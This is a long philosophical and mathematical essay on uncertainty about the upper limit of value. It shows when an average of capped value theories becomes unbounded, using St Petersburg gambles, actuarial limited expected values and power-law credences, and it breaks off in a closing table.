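# Uncertainty about the upper limit of value, and whether it adds up to unlimited value

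## Theories with an upper limit on value, and how to average over them

A theory of value ranks outcomes from worse to better, and many such theories also specify how much better one outcome is than another. They differ on how total value grows as good things are added. On some theories, the billionth happy planet adds as much value as the first. On others, called bounded theories, the total value of all good things can never exceed a fixed limit. A person may feel sure that some bounded theory is right but have little idea where the limit lies. How much that person should risk for very large goods then depends on how the theories with different possible limits average out, and the average need not resemble any of them.

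### Value functions and caps

A value function is a rule that assigns a number to each amount x of good things. These numbers rank outcomes. To rank gambles, we multiply the value of each possible result by its probability, add up the products, and prefer the gamble with the higher total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates this with a doctor choosing among three drugs. Drug A will partly cure the patient. One of drugs B and C is a perfect cure and the other is fatal, but the doctor cannot tell which is which. Suppose death has a value of −100, a full cure 100 and a partial cure 90. Then B and C each average 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, while A gets 90. The doctor should therefore prescribe A, even though one of the other two drugs is certain to be better.

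One way to get such numbers is to derive them from how a theory ranks gambles, as Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) does in discussing how hard a near-best future would be to reach. There, a near-best future is more than twice as good as another future if and only if a coin toss between the near-best future and extinction is better than the other future for sure. So "twice as good" is a claim about which risks are worth taking, and an upper limit on value limits how much risk a better outcome can justify. This method works only for theories that can compare any two gambles and that obey the usual consistency axioms, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s.

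The cap, C, is the upper limit that a bounded theory puts on value. A theory saturates as it nears its cap, meaning that further good things add almost nothing to the value it assigns. The linear view has no cap, so twice the good things are always worth twice as much. The simplest bounded theory, capped-linear, matches the linear view up to the cap and stays at C from then on. Where the linear view assigns a value of x, capped-linear assigns min(x, C), the smaller of x and C. Smoother versions level off gradually. In the last column below, each further unit of good adds about 1% less than the one before it.

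| Good things, x | Linear view | Capped-linear, C = 100 | Smooth curve, cap 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.995 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 99.995 |
| 10^22 | 10^22 | 100 | just under 100 |

A function can be unbounded without being linear. The logarithm of x, for example, eventually exceeds any number, but it grows more and more slowly as x increases.

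A convenient unit for x is a star system's worth, meaning the good that one star system could hold. The table ends where it does because Forethought counts about 10^22 stars in the affectable universe, the part of space that our descendants could ever influence. For simplicity, x for now includes only good things, with no suffering subtracted, and starts from zero, as if nothing of value existed anywhere else.

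### Why people set a cap, and why others refuse

People usually propose a cap on value because they dislike long shots. Forethought offers a choice between a guaranteed "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people at a time live free and happy lives within our solar system, and a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise. If the utopia is worth 1, for one star system, and the near-best future is worth 10^22, then on the linear view the gamble is worth 0.00001 × 10^22 = 10^17 times as much as the utopia. Most people would still think it mad to take the gamble. With a cap of 100, the gamble is worth only 0.001, far less than the utopia.

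The sure utopia wins only because the cap is low, though. On a capped-linear theory, the gamble is worth 0.00001 × C, which exceeds the value of the sure utopia once C is above 100,000. A cap above 10^22 would not change any choice that anyone could ever face, so a theory can have a cap without being cautious in practice.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas 2023) illustrates the worry about long shots with a story. You hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. A devil offers to swap it for a ticket that is good for ten years but works with probability 0.999, then for one that is good for a hundred years with probability 0.999². Each further swap also multiplies the prize by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps the prize is 10^50,000 years, the chance of getting it is below one in 10^21, and you die that night. If extra years have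 linear value, every swap multiplies the value of your ticket by 9.99, so you never stop. If their value is capped-linear with a cap at ten billion years, you take ten swaps, refuse the eleventh, and have a 99% chance of ten billion years.

Beckstead and Thomas call a view reckless if, for any sure good and any probability, however tiny, some finite prize at that probability would be better than the sure good. They call a view timid if it avoids this by capping the value of prizes. A view that ranks gambles by average value is reckless exactly when its value function is unbounded. If there is no cap, then for any sure good and any probability p, there is a prize more than 1/p times as valuable, and a chance p of that prize beats the sure good. If there is a cap, a small enough chance of any prize is worth less than the sure good. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* recounts the economist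 Robert Aumann's argument that, if utilities were unbounded, then at any odds some prize would make the lottery preferable to a long and happy life.

A more technical complaint about unbounded value functions is that they allow gambles like the St Petersburg gamble, which offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the average, and there are infinitely many, so the gamble comes out better than any prize it can give. Whatever you won, you would want to swap it for another go. A bounded value function rules out such gambles.

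One objection to an upper limit on value is that, although extra money matters less to a person the more they have, it is hard to see why a rescue should count for less because other rescues came before it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether saving C's life matters less because you have already saved A and B. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, endorses Bradley Monton's version of the objection, which is that one can always add more orphans to those a decision would help, and each added orphan's well-being matters just as much as that of the orphans already counted.

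Caps on value also produce odd choices when the probabilities are ordinary. Beckstead and Thomas suppose that ten billion happy years bring you very near the limit, and that you must choose between two bets on a fair coin. The first gives ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. Near the cap, the extra happy years add almost no value, so the extra second of misery outweighs them and the bounded view favours the first bet. Neither bounded nor unbounded theories satisfy everyone, which is partly why people spread their confidence over several theories.

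### Acting on several theories at once

In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) consider a person who must act while having some credence (a degree of confidence between 0 and 1) in each of several moral theories. Each theory assigns options a choiceworthiness, the strength of the reasons for choosing them. Their default rule is to maximize expected choiceworthiness. The person averages each option's choiceworthiness over the theories, weighting each theory by their credence in it, and picks the option with the highest average.

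Baker works an example. Someone has credence 1/3 in Kantian ethics and 2/3 in classical utilitarianism, and could tell a lie to smooth over a trivial social awkwardness. For the Kantian a great deal hangs on this, so truth-telling scores 10 and lying −100. For the utilitarian hardly anything does: truth-telling scores 1 and lying 2. The averages are

- truth: 1/3 × 10 + 2/3 × 1 = 4
- lie: 1/3 × (−100) + 2/3 × 2 = −32

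so the person should tell the truth, despite thinking it more likely than not that lying is right.

To support treating moral doubt like doubt about the weather, MacAskill and colleagues compare it with doubt about arithmetic. Whether the thousandth digit of π is a 7 is a matter of necessity, yet someone who hasn't worked it out should pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is. Some philosophers reject the comparison and hold that what you ought to do depends on the true morality, whatever you believe about it. Others say you should follow the theory you find most likely, but this works badly when many of the theories are similar. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone with 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, the view that benefits to the worse off count for more. This person would follow utilitarianism despite being 98% sure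 it is false. Theories that differ only in the height of their cap are similar in the same way, so averaging over them seems more sensible.

For theories on which only the amount of good matters, an option's choiceworthiness is the value of what it brings about. Averaging the theories' values for each amount x gives the average value function V(x), and the uncertain person should rank gambles as if V were the true value function. Suppose your credence is split evenly between capped-linear theories with C = 100 and C = 10,000. Up to 100 star systems, the two theories agree, and V(x) = x. Between 100 and 10,000, one theory has reached its cap, so each new star system adds only half a unit to V, and V(1,000) = (100 + 1,000)/2 = 550. Past 10,000, more star systems add nothing, and V stays at 5,050.

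### The need for a common scale

All these averages can depend on the unit chosen for each theory's value function. Choices between gambles determine a value function except for its zero and unit, which can be chosen freely, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. In the notation of MacAskill and colleagues, if CW represents a theory's judgements, then so does k·CW + c, for any positive k and any c. The choice of k makes no difference within one theory, but it can change the result of averaging across theories. Dividing the Kantian scores in Baker's example by 100 changes none of a Kantian's judgements about gambles. But truth-telling then averages 1/3 × 0.1 + 2/3 × 1 = 0.7 and lying averages 1/3 × (−1) + 2/3 × 2 = 1.0, so the advice changes from telling the truth to lying.

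So the theories need a common scale that doesn't come from their separate rankings. One approach, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "common ground", looks for something that has the same value under the rival theories. If you are unsure whether beauty has value in addition to welfare, it is natural to treat a unit of welfare as worth the same either way. The same approach can be applied to capped theories. A person who accepts a cap of 100 and a person who accepts a cap of 10,000 will make the same choices whenever fewer than 100 star systems are at stake, so it seems reasonable to give the first star system the same value under both caps. Under this approach, which we call equal-slope scaling, every theory gives the first unit of good the same value or, where the curve bends from the start, has the same slope at zero. One could instead make the whole distance from zero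 to the cap equal across theories, with very different results. The calculations use equal-slope scaling until the section on the common scale, which tests that choice.

### Three states of mind

Someone who is almost sure of a cap of 100 might still leave one chance in a million that the linear view is right. For large x, the average is then roughly 100 + x/1,000,000, which is about 10^16 at 10^22 star systems. The 0.001% gamble from before is now worth about 10^11, against 1 for the sure utopia, so this person must take it. Beckstead and Thomas prove the general result with few assumptions. If you and each theory rank gambles by expected utility, and you follow the theories' rankings wherever they don't conflict, then a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi implies that your value function is a sum of theirs with positive weights. One unbounded term makes the sum unbounded, so you are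 reckless however small your credence in the reckless theory. The theories don't need a common scale, because the result holds for any positive weights.

Someone who is certain that value is capped at C has no need to average over theories. For them, V(x) = min(x, C), and they are timid.

The remaining case is a person who is certain that value has an upper limit but unsure how high it is. Baker doubts that anyone with real moral uncertainty can rule out every unbounded theory, and for most people that is probably right. But someone could conclude from gambles like St Petersburg that unbounded value functions are incoherent, and so have a principled reason to give them no credence. The proof from Harsanyi's theorem would then not apply, because every theory in the sum would be timid.

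If the list of possible caps is finite, the average is capped at the average of the caps, as with the 5,050 above. But the list may be infinite. Someone who can't name a number that the cap is sure to lie below will have some credence in caps above a thousand, above a million, above 10^22, and so on without end. That credence shrinks as the caps get higher but never reaches zero. An exchange in an online discussion of unbounded utilities briefly raised the question of whether, in this case, the expected cap could be infinite even though the cap is certain to be finite.

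Put exactly, let p₁, p₂, p₃, … be credences that add up to 1, attached to finite caps C₁, C₂, C₃, …, with zero credence in any theory without a cap. The average value function is

V(x) = p₁·min(x, C₁) + p₂·min(x, C₂) + p₃·min(x, C₃) + …

Whether V(x) has an upper bound is a separate question from whether it can stay nearly proportional to x, so that the person chooses as a believer in the linear view would. With a single cap of 10^30, V is bounded but exactly linear across all 10^22 star systems within reach. If V instead grew like the logarithm of x, it would be unbounded, yet going from 10^21 star systems to 10^22 would add no more value than going from one to ten.

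## When an average of capped theories grows without limit

Whether the average value function V has an upper bound depends on how quickly credence falls as the possible caps rise. For example, suppose someone divides their credence among three capped-linear theories, with 0.5 in a cap of 10 star systems' worth, 0.3 in a cap of 1,000, and 0.2 in a cap of 1,000,000.

### What the next unit is worth

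Up to 10 star systems, the three theories agree, so V(10) = 10. By 1,000, the first theory has been stuck at 10 for a long time, while the other two still count every star system in full:

V(1,000) = 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 505

At a million star systems the last theory reaches its cap:

V(1,000,000) = 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 1,000,000 = 200,305

After that V is flat. Between these points it climbs in straight lines, each less steep than the one before.

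| Star systems so far | Caps still out of reach | Value of one more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 10; 1,000; 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 10 to 1,000 | 1,000; 1,000,000 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 to 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.2 |
| over 1,000,000 | none | 0 |

Each number in the last column is the person's credence that the cap is still higher, which is the tail probability S(x). One more star system is worth exactly that credence. Adding up the stretches gives the same total as before: 10 × 1 + 990 × 0.5 + 999,000 × 0.2 = 200,305.

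This works for any credences about the cap. Think of x as a stack of thin slices. On a theory with cap C, a slice at height t counts in full if t is below C and counts for nothing otherwise, and min(x, C) is the total of the slices that count. If you are unsure about C, the slice at height t counts on average for S(t), your credence that the cap is above t. Adding up the slices from 0 to x gives

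V(x) = E[min(x, C)] = ∫₀ˣ S(t) dt

where E means the credence-weighted average. So V has slope S(x) at x. Since S can only fall as x increases, V never gets steeper. Someone who averages over capped-linear theories may value extra star systems less and less, but never more and more.

Actuaries use the same formula. R Documentation's *elev {actuar}*, the manual page for a command that computes this average from insurance data, calls it the limited expected value. The textbook chapter *Modeling Claim Severity* derives the integral for a policy that pays losses in full up to a limit u and pays u for anything larger. The insurer knows the limit and is uncertain about the loss, whereas here the uncertainty is about the limit and the amount of good is known. The same formula applies because min(x, C) doesn't depend on which of the two is uncertain.

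In one of the chapter's exam questions, an insurer covers a company's medical bills up to a million dollars. The bills have about an 81% chance of exceeding that limit, and the insurer's expected payment is about $935,000. Raising the limit by a dollar would increase the expected payment by about 81 cents, because the insurer would pay the extra dollar only if the bills exceeded a million. Likewise, an extra star system adds value only if the cap on value is higher than the value you already have.

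The chapter also splits any loss into the part below the limit and the part above it. If we split the cap at x in the same way, the average cap equals V(x) plus the average amount by which the cap exceeds x. In the example with three theories, the average cap is 200,305. At 1,000 star systems, V has reached 505, and the remaining 199,800 comes entirely from a theory that the person thinks is probably false.

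### When the expected cap is infinite

V never decreases, so either it levels off somewhere or it eventually passes every number. Which of these happens depends on the expected cap, the credence-weighted average of all the caps:

E[C] = p₁C₁ + p₂C₂ + p₃C₃ + …

If this sum is finite, V can't exceed it, because no theory's value for x exceeds its own cap. If the sum is infinite, V has no upper bound. In that case, for any number, say a billion, some finite set of terms adds up to more than that number. When x equals the largest cap among those terms, all of their theories have reached their caps, so together they contribute more than a billion to V(x), and the remaining theories can only add to that.

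So V is unbounded exactly when the expected cap is infinite. This can't happen with finitely many theories, because a finite sum of finite numbers is finite. Beckstead and Thomas write their weighted sum for a finite list of theories, and in that case a person who gives credence only to timid theories will be timid too. But if the list is infinite, the average can be reckless even when every theory is timid.

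A person with an infinite expected cap still values every possible future at some finite amount. Every theory gives x star systems a value of at most x, so V(x) is also at most x, and is finite for every finite x. Only the average of the caps is infinite. But for any future, there is another that the person values at least one whole unit more.

Part of what makes this confusing is that "I'm certain that value has an upper limit" can mean two things. It can mean that every theory you take seriously has a cap, or that there is some number which none of the caps exceeds. The second claim guarantees that V is bounded, and the first does not. But V can be bounded even when only the first is true. Suppose the possible caps are 2, 4, 8 and so on forever, with credences 2/3, 2/9, 2/27 and so on, each a third of the one before. No number is above all of these caps, yet the expected cap is

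2/3 × 2 + 2/9 × 4 + 2/27 × 8 + … = 4/3 + 8/9 + 16/27 + … = 4

and V never gets past 4.

The distinction matters for a proposal that Baker discusses. If rational people must have bounded utility functions, and moral theories must be fit for rational people to adopt, then perhaps every moral theory worth including in the average is bounded, and long shots no longer dominate. Baker doubts that anyone can rule out every unbounded theory, but the proposal has a gap even if someone can. Baker counts a function as bounded if its values always stay between two numbers, and those numbers can differ from one theory to the next. If the upper bounds rise fast enough relative to the credences, the average is still unbounded. The proposal also needs a finite expected cap, which the argument about rational people doesn't supply.

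### Caps that keep doubling

To get an infinite expected cap, keep the caps 2, 4, 8 and so on, but only halve the credence at each step. The cap is then 2ⁿ with credence 2⁻ⁿ: a 1/2 credence in a cap of 2, 1/4 in a cap of 4, 1/8 in a cap of 8. The credences add up to 1, and every theory contributes exactly 1 to the expected cap:

1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

For V at 2ⁿ star systems, the theories fall into two groups. The first n theories have reached their caps and contribute 1 each. The remaining theories all have higher caps, so each values the 2ⁿ star systems at 2ⁿ. The credence in them adds up to 2⁻ⁿ, so together they contribute 2⁻ⁿ × 2ⁿ = 1. Hence

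V(2ⁿ) = n + 1

Two star systems are worth 2, four are worth 3, eight are worth 4, and 1,024 are worth 11. V grows by one unit each time the amount of good doubles, so it has no upper limit.

The growth is very slow, however. The 10^22 star systems within reach are a little more than 2^73, so together they are worth about 74 times as much as the first one. The earlier gamble, with a 0.001% chance of the near-best future, is worth about 0.0007, so this person keeps the sure utopia. They would accept a 0.001% chance of something worth more than 100,000, but that would take over 2^99,999 star systems. The person is reckless by definition, since at any odds some prize is large enough to tempt them, but the affectable universe is too small to contain the prize needed here.

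The caps here have the same values and probabilities as the prizes in the St Petersburg gamble. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry *The St. Petersburg Paradox* describes this gamble as a coin-tossing game in which you win 2ⁿ dollars if heads first comes up on flip n. Beckstead and Thomas use a version that never pays more than 2ⁿ, and note that its average payout is greater than n. The average is exactly n + 1, the same as V(2ⁿ), because limiting the prizes to 2ⁿ is the same calculation as stopping at 2ⁿ star systems when the cap is uncertain.

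A lecture note also called *The St Petersburg Paradox* limits the prizes for a more practical reason, which is that a casino can't pay out more than it has. The note's game counts the heads before the first tail, so the payments are half as large. By its formula, a casino with $10,000 can offer a game worth about $7.61. The game's value grows without limit as the casino gets richer, but each doubling of the casino's wealth adds only 50 cents. The casino's wealth corresponds to the amount of good, and the prize it owes corresponds to the cap.

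People have also applied the doubling numbers to the amount of good itself. In the online discussion of *Utilitarianism is irrational or self undermining*, one commenter objects that our actions can only affect a finite region of space. Another asks whether anyone can name a definite upper limit on the region's size, and suggests that otherwise one could consider a size of 2ⁿ with probability 1/2ⁿ. That uncertainty is about the physical world, whereas the expected cap can be infinite even if you know exactly how many star systems there are.

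### How quickly credence has to fall

If credences fall to two-thirds each time the cap doubles, V grows much faster than with halving. If they fall to a third, V levels off at 4. V's growth therefore depends on how fast S(x) falls. Power laws, where S(x) = x^(−α), are a convenient family to study. Suppose the caps start at 1, so that the person is sure that the first star system counts in full. The tail index α then measures how quickly the person's credence in a cap above a given level falls as that level rises. If α = 1, the credence falls to a tenth when the level rises tenfold. If α = 2, it falls to a hundredth. If α = 1/2, the level has to rise a hundredfold before the credence falls to a tenth.

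The first unit contributes 1 to V, and the rest comes from integrating t^(−α) from 1 to x. There are three cases:

- For α above 1, V(x) = α/(α − 1) − x^(1−α)/(α − 1). The second term shrinks to nothing, so V levels off at α/(α − 1).
- For α = 1, V(x) = 1 + ln x, where ln is the natural logarithm. V has no upper bound.
- For α below 1, V(x) = (x^(1−α) − α)/(1 − α). V has no upper bound and grows like the power x^(1−α).

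The first formula is in the actuarial table *Limited Expected Values*, in the row for the single-parameter Pareto distribution, which is the statistician's name for this kind of power law. Some examples:

| α | Credence in a cap above 1,000 | V(1,000) | V(10^22) | Upper limit of V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000001 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1.1 | 0.0005 | 6.0 | 10.9 | 11 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 7.9 | 51.7 | none |
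| 0.9 | 0.002 | 11.0 | 1,576 | none |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 62 | 2 × 10^11 | none |

The doubling example behaves like the α = 1 case. Its tail probability falls in steps but always lies between 1/x and 2/x, so its V also grows logarithmically.

The caps in this table are very low because the power law starts at 1. With α = 1, half of the credence goes to caps below 2. If the power law started at a cap of a million instead, V would equal x up to a million and 1,000,000 × (1 + ln(x/1,000,000)) after that, or about 38 million at x = 10^22. Changing the starting point changes the values of V, but whether V is bounded depends only on the tail.

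V has an upper limit when α is just above 1 and none when α is just below 1, but the difference is barely noticeable at any scale we could reach. At 10^22, V is about 41 with α = 1.01, where its upper limit is 101, and about 67 with α = 0.99, where it has no upper limit. Nobody's credences about moral theories are precise enough to distinguish an α of 1.01 from one of 0.99.

Near α = 1, the index alone doesn't determine whether V(x) has an upper bound. If S(x) is 1/(x(1 + ln x)), slightly smaller than in the case α = 1, then V(x) = 1 + ln(1 + ln x). This grows without limit, but so slowly that all 10^22 star systems together are worth less than 5. If S(x) is 1/(x(1 + ln x)²), V(x) never exceeds 2.

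Moving a tiny amount of credence can also change whether V is bounded. Suppose α = 1 again, and you decide that no cap can be higher than 10^100, so you move all your credence in higher caps, which is 10^(−100), down to that one. Your V is the same as before for every amount up to 10^100, so you make the same choices in every situation that could arise with 10^22 star systems. But V now levels off at about 231 instead of growing without limit. This makes a claim such as "my V is unbounded" hard to take as a report of anything a person could find by looking at their own choices.

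Even when the expected cap is finite, it can be very high. Suppose you are unsure how many zeros the cap has, and your credence about that number follows a bell curve centred on 3, with a standard deviation of 3. You then think the cap is as likely to be below 1,000 as above it, and you have about two-thirds credence that it is between 1 and a million. This gives the cap a lognormal distribution, whose tail eventually falls faster than any power law, so V is bounded. But rare, very high caps make up nearly all of the average, so the expected cap, and therefore the upper limit of V, is about 2 × 10^13, some twenty billion times the median cap.

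Doubt about the shape of the tail makes an infinite expected cap easier to arrive at. Forethought makes a related point about how much value different uses of resources produce. If you are merely uncertain whether a distribution has a fat tail, meaning one that thins out slowly, then your overall expected distribution has a fat tail. For caps, suppose you are 99% confident that α = 2 is the right description of the evidence and leave 1% for α = 1. Your average is then

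V(x) = 0.99 × (2 − 1/x) + 0.01 × (1 + ln x)

The logarithm has a small weight, but it still grows without limit, so V is unbounded. To be sure of a finite expected cap, a person must therefore give no credence to any tail with an infinite expected cap. This is a demanding requirement, similar to the earlier one to give no credence to the linear view. The effect in this example is tiny, however. V is about 2.5 at 10^22 star systems and would reach 3 only at roughly 10^44.

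### Theories that level off gradually

Capped-linear theories have a sharp corner at the cap, where one star system adds its full value and the next adds nothing. This seems odd, and few people would defend it. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a smoother kind of theory, bounded total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing and then applies a function that always increases but stays below an upper bound. Its example is the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), an S-shaped curve that is almost straight for small positive amounts and then flattens.

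Replacing the corner with a curve doesn't change whether the average has an upper bound. For a cap of C, the smooth curve from the first table, C(1 − e^(−x/C)), always lies between about 63% of min(x, C) and min(x, C) itself. The ratio is lowest when x equals C, where the capped-linear theory has just reached its cap and the smooth theory is at 1 − 1/e of it. Because these bounds hold for every cap, the average of the smooth theories lies between 0.63·V(x) and V(x), where V is the average of the capped-linear theories. So either both averages have an upper bound or neither does. In the doubling example, the smooth average at 2ⁿ is between 0.63(n + 1) and n + 1. For curves of the form C·tanh(x/C), the same argument works with 76% in place of 63%.

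Uncertainty about a sharp cap can also produce the smooth curve. *Limited Expected Values* lists θ(1 − e^(−x/θ)) for the exponential distribution with an average of θ. So someone who accepts only capped-linear theories, with an expected cap of 100 and a credence of e^(−t/100) that the cap is above t, values every amount the same as someone who is certain of the smooth theory with a cap of 100. They would make the same choices between any gambles, although the first thinks there is a 37% chance that the cap is above 100 and the second is sure that it isn't.

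The percentages above rely on every theory having the same shape, stretched to fit its cap. If theories with higher caps approached those caps disproportionately slowly, V could grow much more slowly than the capped-linear average. V would still be unbounded whenever the expected cap is infinite, because each theory gets as close to its cap as you like once x is large enough, and the argument with the billion uses only finitely many theories at a time.

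## How closely the average can resemble a linear view

An average with no upper limit can still be nothing like the linear view. With α = 1, V is unbounded, yet all 10^22 star systems together are worth only about 52 times as much as the first one. One simple way to compare V with the linear view is to look at V(x)/x, the average worth of a star system when there are x of them. On the linear view, this is 1 for every x.

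### What happens in the limit

On a capped-linear theory with cap C, the average worth of a star system is 1 until the number of star systems, x, reaches C, and C/x after that. With a cap of 100, the average is 1/10 at a thousand star systems and 1/10,000 at a million. A higher cap only delays the fall. Only the linear view keeps the average at 1 however large x gets. So if p is a person's credence that there is no cap, and V(x) is the credence-weighted average of the theories' values for x star systems, V(x)/x should approach p as x grows.

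To prove it, count the linear view as having a cap above every level, so that S(t) includes p. V(x) is at least px, because the linear view alone contributes that much. For an upper bound, pick any level t below x. Each of the first t star systems adds at most 1 to V, and each later one adds at most S(t), since S never rises. Hence

p ≤ V(x)/x ≤ t/x + S(t)

As t increases, S(t) falls towards p. If t is high enough that S(t) is within one in a billion of p, and x is at least a billion times t, then V(x)/x is within two in a billion of p. The same argument works for any other margin.

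If p is zero, V(x)/x therefore tends to zero, and V eventually drops below every rising straight line through the origin. With α = 1/2, for instance, V(x) = 2√x − 1, which drops below x/1,000 at about 4 million star systems and below x/1,000,000 at about 4 trillion.

If p is above zero, the linear view eventually dominates the average. Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, prove a result of this kind about the ranking of populations of different sizes. As the number of lives at stake grows, averaging over theories leads a person towards the choices of the total view, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, and of critical-level views, which add up wellbeing above some threshold, even if the person has little credence in those theories. For a person with zero credence in the linear view, no theory can dominate permanently. Under every theory they consider possible,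 value stops growing at some point, and they have less credence in the theories under which it continues to grow beyond that point.

### Nearly linear as far as anyone can reach

The limit may apply only to amounts of good far beyond 10^22 star systems. Up to any finite amount, V can be as close to a straight line as you like, even if you have no credence in the linear view. For example, if you have 99% credence that the cap is above 10^22, each of the first 10^22 star systems adds between 0.99 and 1 to V, so V(x) stays between 0.99x and x over that range.

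That takes near-certainty that the cap is very high. Someone with almost no idea where the cap lies can end up in a similar position. Suppose they think it is somewhere between 1 and 10^100 and spread their credence evenly over the orders of magnitude, with 1% for caps from 1 to 10, 1% for caps from 10 to 100, and so on. Then S(x) = 1 − log₁₀(x)/100 within that range, and integrating gives

V(x)/x = 1 − (ln x − 1)/(100 ln 10) − 1/(100x ln 10)

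For large x this is very nearly 1.004 − log₁₀(x)/100.

| Star systems, x | Credence in a higher cap | V(x)/x |
|---|---|---|
| 10^10 | 0.90 | 0.904 |
| 10^22 | 0.78 | 0.784 |
| 10^50 | 0.50 | 0.504 |
| 10^100 | 0 | 0.004 |

V(x)/x is always slightly above the credence that the cap is higher than x. This is because V(x)/x averages the credence in a cap above each level from 0 to x, and nine-tenths of those levels lie between x/10 and x.

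This average has an upper limit of about 4 × 10^97, which is the expected cap. About 90% of that limit comes from caps above 10^99, to which the person gives only 1% credence. V stays above the line x/1,000 until x is about 4 × 10^100, whereas the unbounded average with α = 1/2 dropped below that line at x = 4 million. So a bounded average can look linear at every scale that matters, even though some unbounded averages are far from linear.

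### The growth exponent

V(x)/x compares the value of the average star system with that of the first, which isn't always the comparison that matters for choice. The person with a credence of one in a million in the linear view and the rest in a cap of 100 has a V(x)/x of only about 0.000001 at 10^22 star systems. But multiplying a value function by a positive constant changes no choices, so a line with a slope of 0.000001 leads to the same choices as a line with a slope of 1. When very large futures are at stake, this person therefore chooses almost exactly as a believer in the linear view would.

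A better measure for such choices is the local growth exponent,

g(x) = xV′(x)/V(x)

which is roughly the percentage by which V grows when x grows by 1%. Since V′(x) = S(x), it is also the worth of the next star system divided by the average worth of those so far. The next one is never worth more than the average, so g is never above 1. It is 1 on the linear view and 0 wherever V is flat. For the person with one chance in a million for the linear view, g is about 0.0001 at 10^4 star systems, 0.5 at 10^8, and practically 1 at 10^22.

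Economists call this ratio the elasticity of utility. In *Convergence of Optimal Expected Utility for a Sequence of Discrete-Time Markets*, Kreps and Schachermayer (2019) study its behaviour at very high wealth to find out when an investor who trades at fixed intervals can do about as well as one who trades continuously. They note that for a utility function that gets steadily less steep, the elasticity's upper limit at high wealth is at most 1, and is 0 if utility is bounded. Even when utility is bounded, though, the elasticity can stay close to 1 over a very wide range before it falls to 0. With the even spread over orders of magnitude, g is 0.994 at 10^22, is still 0.96 at 10^90, and reaches 0 only at 10^100.

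For power-law credences with α below 1, dividing xS(x) by V(x) gives

g(x) = (1 − α)/(1 − αx^(α−1))

which tends to 1 − α. With α = 1, g(x) = 1/(1 + ln x), which tends to 0 but is still about 0.02 at 10^22.

The limit of 1 − α holds even without an exact power law, as long as, at high enough levels, multiplying the level by any factor t multiplies the credence in a higher cap by nearly t^(−α). Jovan Karamata proved this general result in 1930, and Cadena and Kratz (2014) state it in *An extension of the class of regularly varying functions*. For α below 1, the converse also holds, so g tends to 1 − α only if the credences behave this way. According to *Toward a Hazard Rate Framework for Regular and Rapid Variation* (2025), if g settles at ρ, then at large scales multiplying x by t multiplies V by about t^ρ. With α = 1/2, ρ is also 1/2, so a hundred times as many star systems are worth about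 ten times as much.

Suppose someone can either have 10^21 star systems for certain or gamble on 10^22, with nothing if they lose. A believer in the linear view takes the gamble if the chance of winning is above 10%. That threshold rises to 10.1% with the even spread, 32% with α = 1/2, and 96% with α = 1.

V need not stay near a straight line even if its exponent tends to 1. Kreps and Schachermayer give the example x/ln x, whose exponent tends to 1 although the function eventually drops below every rising line. V behaves very similarly if the credence in a cap above x is 1/(1 + ln x), so that squaring a high level only about halves the credence. The person is then 98% sure that the cap is below 10^22. At that level, V(x)/x is only about 0.02, but the 2% credence in higher caps accounts for nearly all of V. The value of g is therefore 0.98, and the person trades off very large futures almost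 as if value were linear.

The exponent may also never settle. One of the examples in Cadena and Kratz corresponds to possible caps of 100, 10^4, 10^8, 10^16 and so on, each the square of the one before. For each of these caps, the credence that the true cap is higher is 1 divided by that cap, so the person is 99% sure that the cap is 100. From 10^12 to 10^16 star systems, V grows about 5,000-fold, half as much as on the linear view. From 10^16 to 10^22 it grows by 1%. After about 10^24 it climbs steeply again, until it reaches the next cap at 10^32. This V is unbounded, and whether it looks linear or flat depends on how many star systems there already are.

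### Easygoing and fussy views

How much this matters depends on which futures we compare. In *No Easy Eutopia*, written for Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill examine whether very good futures are a broad or a narrow target. They compare each future with a best feasible future, defined as one at the 99.99th percentile of possible outcomes. The best feasible future has a value of 1, extinction has a value of 0, and a future with a value above 0.5 is "mostly-great".

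A view is fussy if it implies that mostly-great futures are very unlikely, say below 1%, given that humanity survives and people make no more serious effort than today to bring about the best outcomes. It is easygoing to the extent that it implies such futures are likely. On what the essay calls "easygoing liberalism", abundance and freedom are more or less all that a mostly-great future needs, so the common-sense utopia counts as one even though it is confined to one solar system. On the linear view, it falls far short, because 20 billion galaxies are within reach and even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of what was possible.

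On a capped-linear theory, the common-sense utopia is mostly great only if the cap is less than twice the utopia's value. Forethought therefore warns that a theory with a very high cap is approximately linear in practice. MacAskill adds in a note to the same essay (*Better Futures*, 2025) that such a theory is hard to motivate, because a high cap no longer fits the intuition that this utopia is close to the best we could do.

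The essay mostly classifies theories one at a time, but a person who is unsure about the cap needs to classify V. Suppose the common-sense utopia is worth one star system, and the best feasible future fills all 10^22 star systems with as much good as they can hold. On the essay's scale, the utopia's value is then V(1)/V(10^22). The last column of the table gives the smallest future that would count as mostly great.

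| Credences about the cap | Upper limit of V | Utopia's share of the best future's value | Star systems needed for half that value |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 2 | 2 | 50% | 1 |
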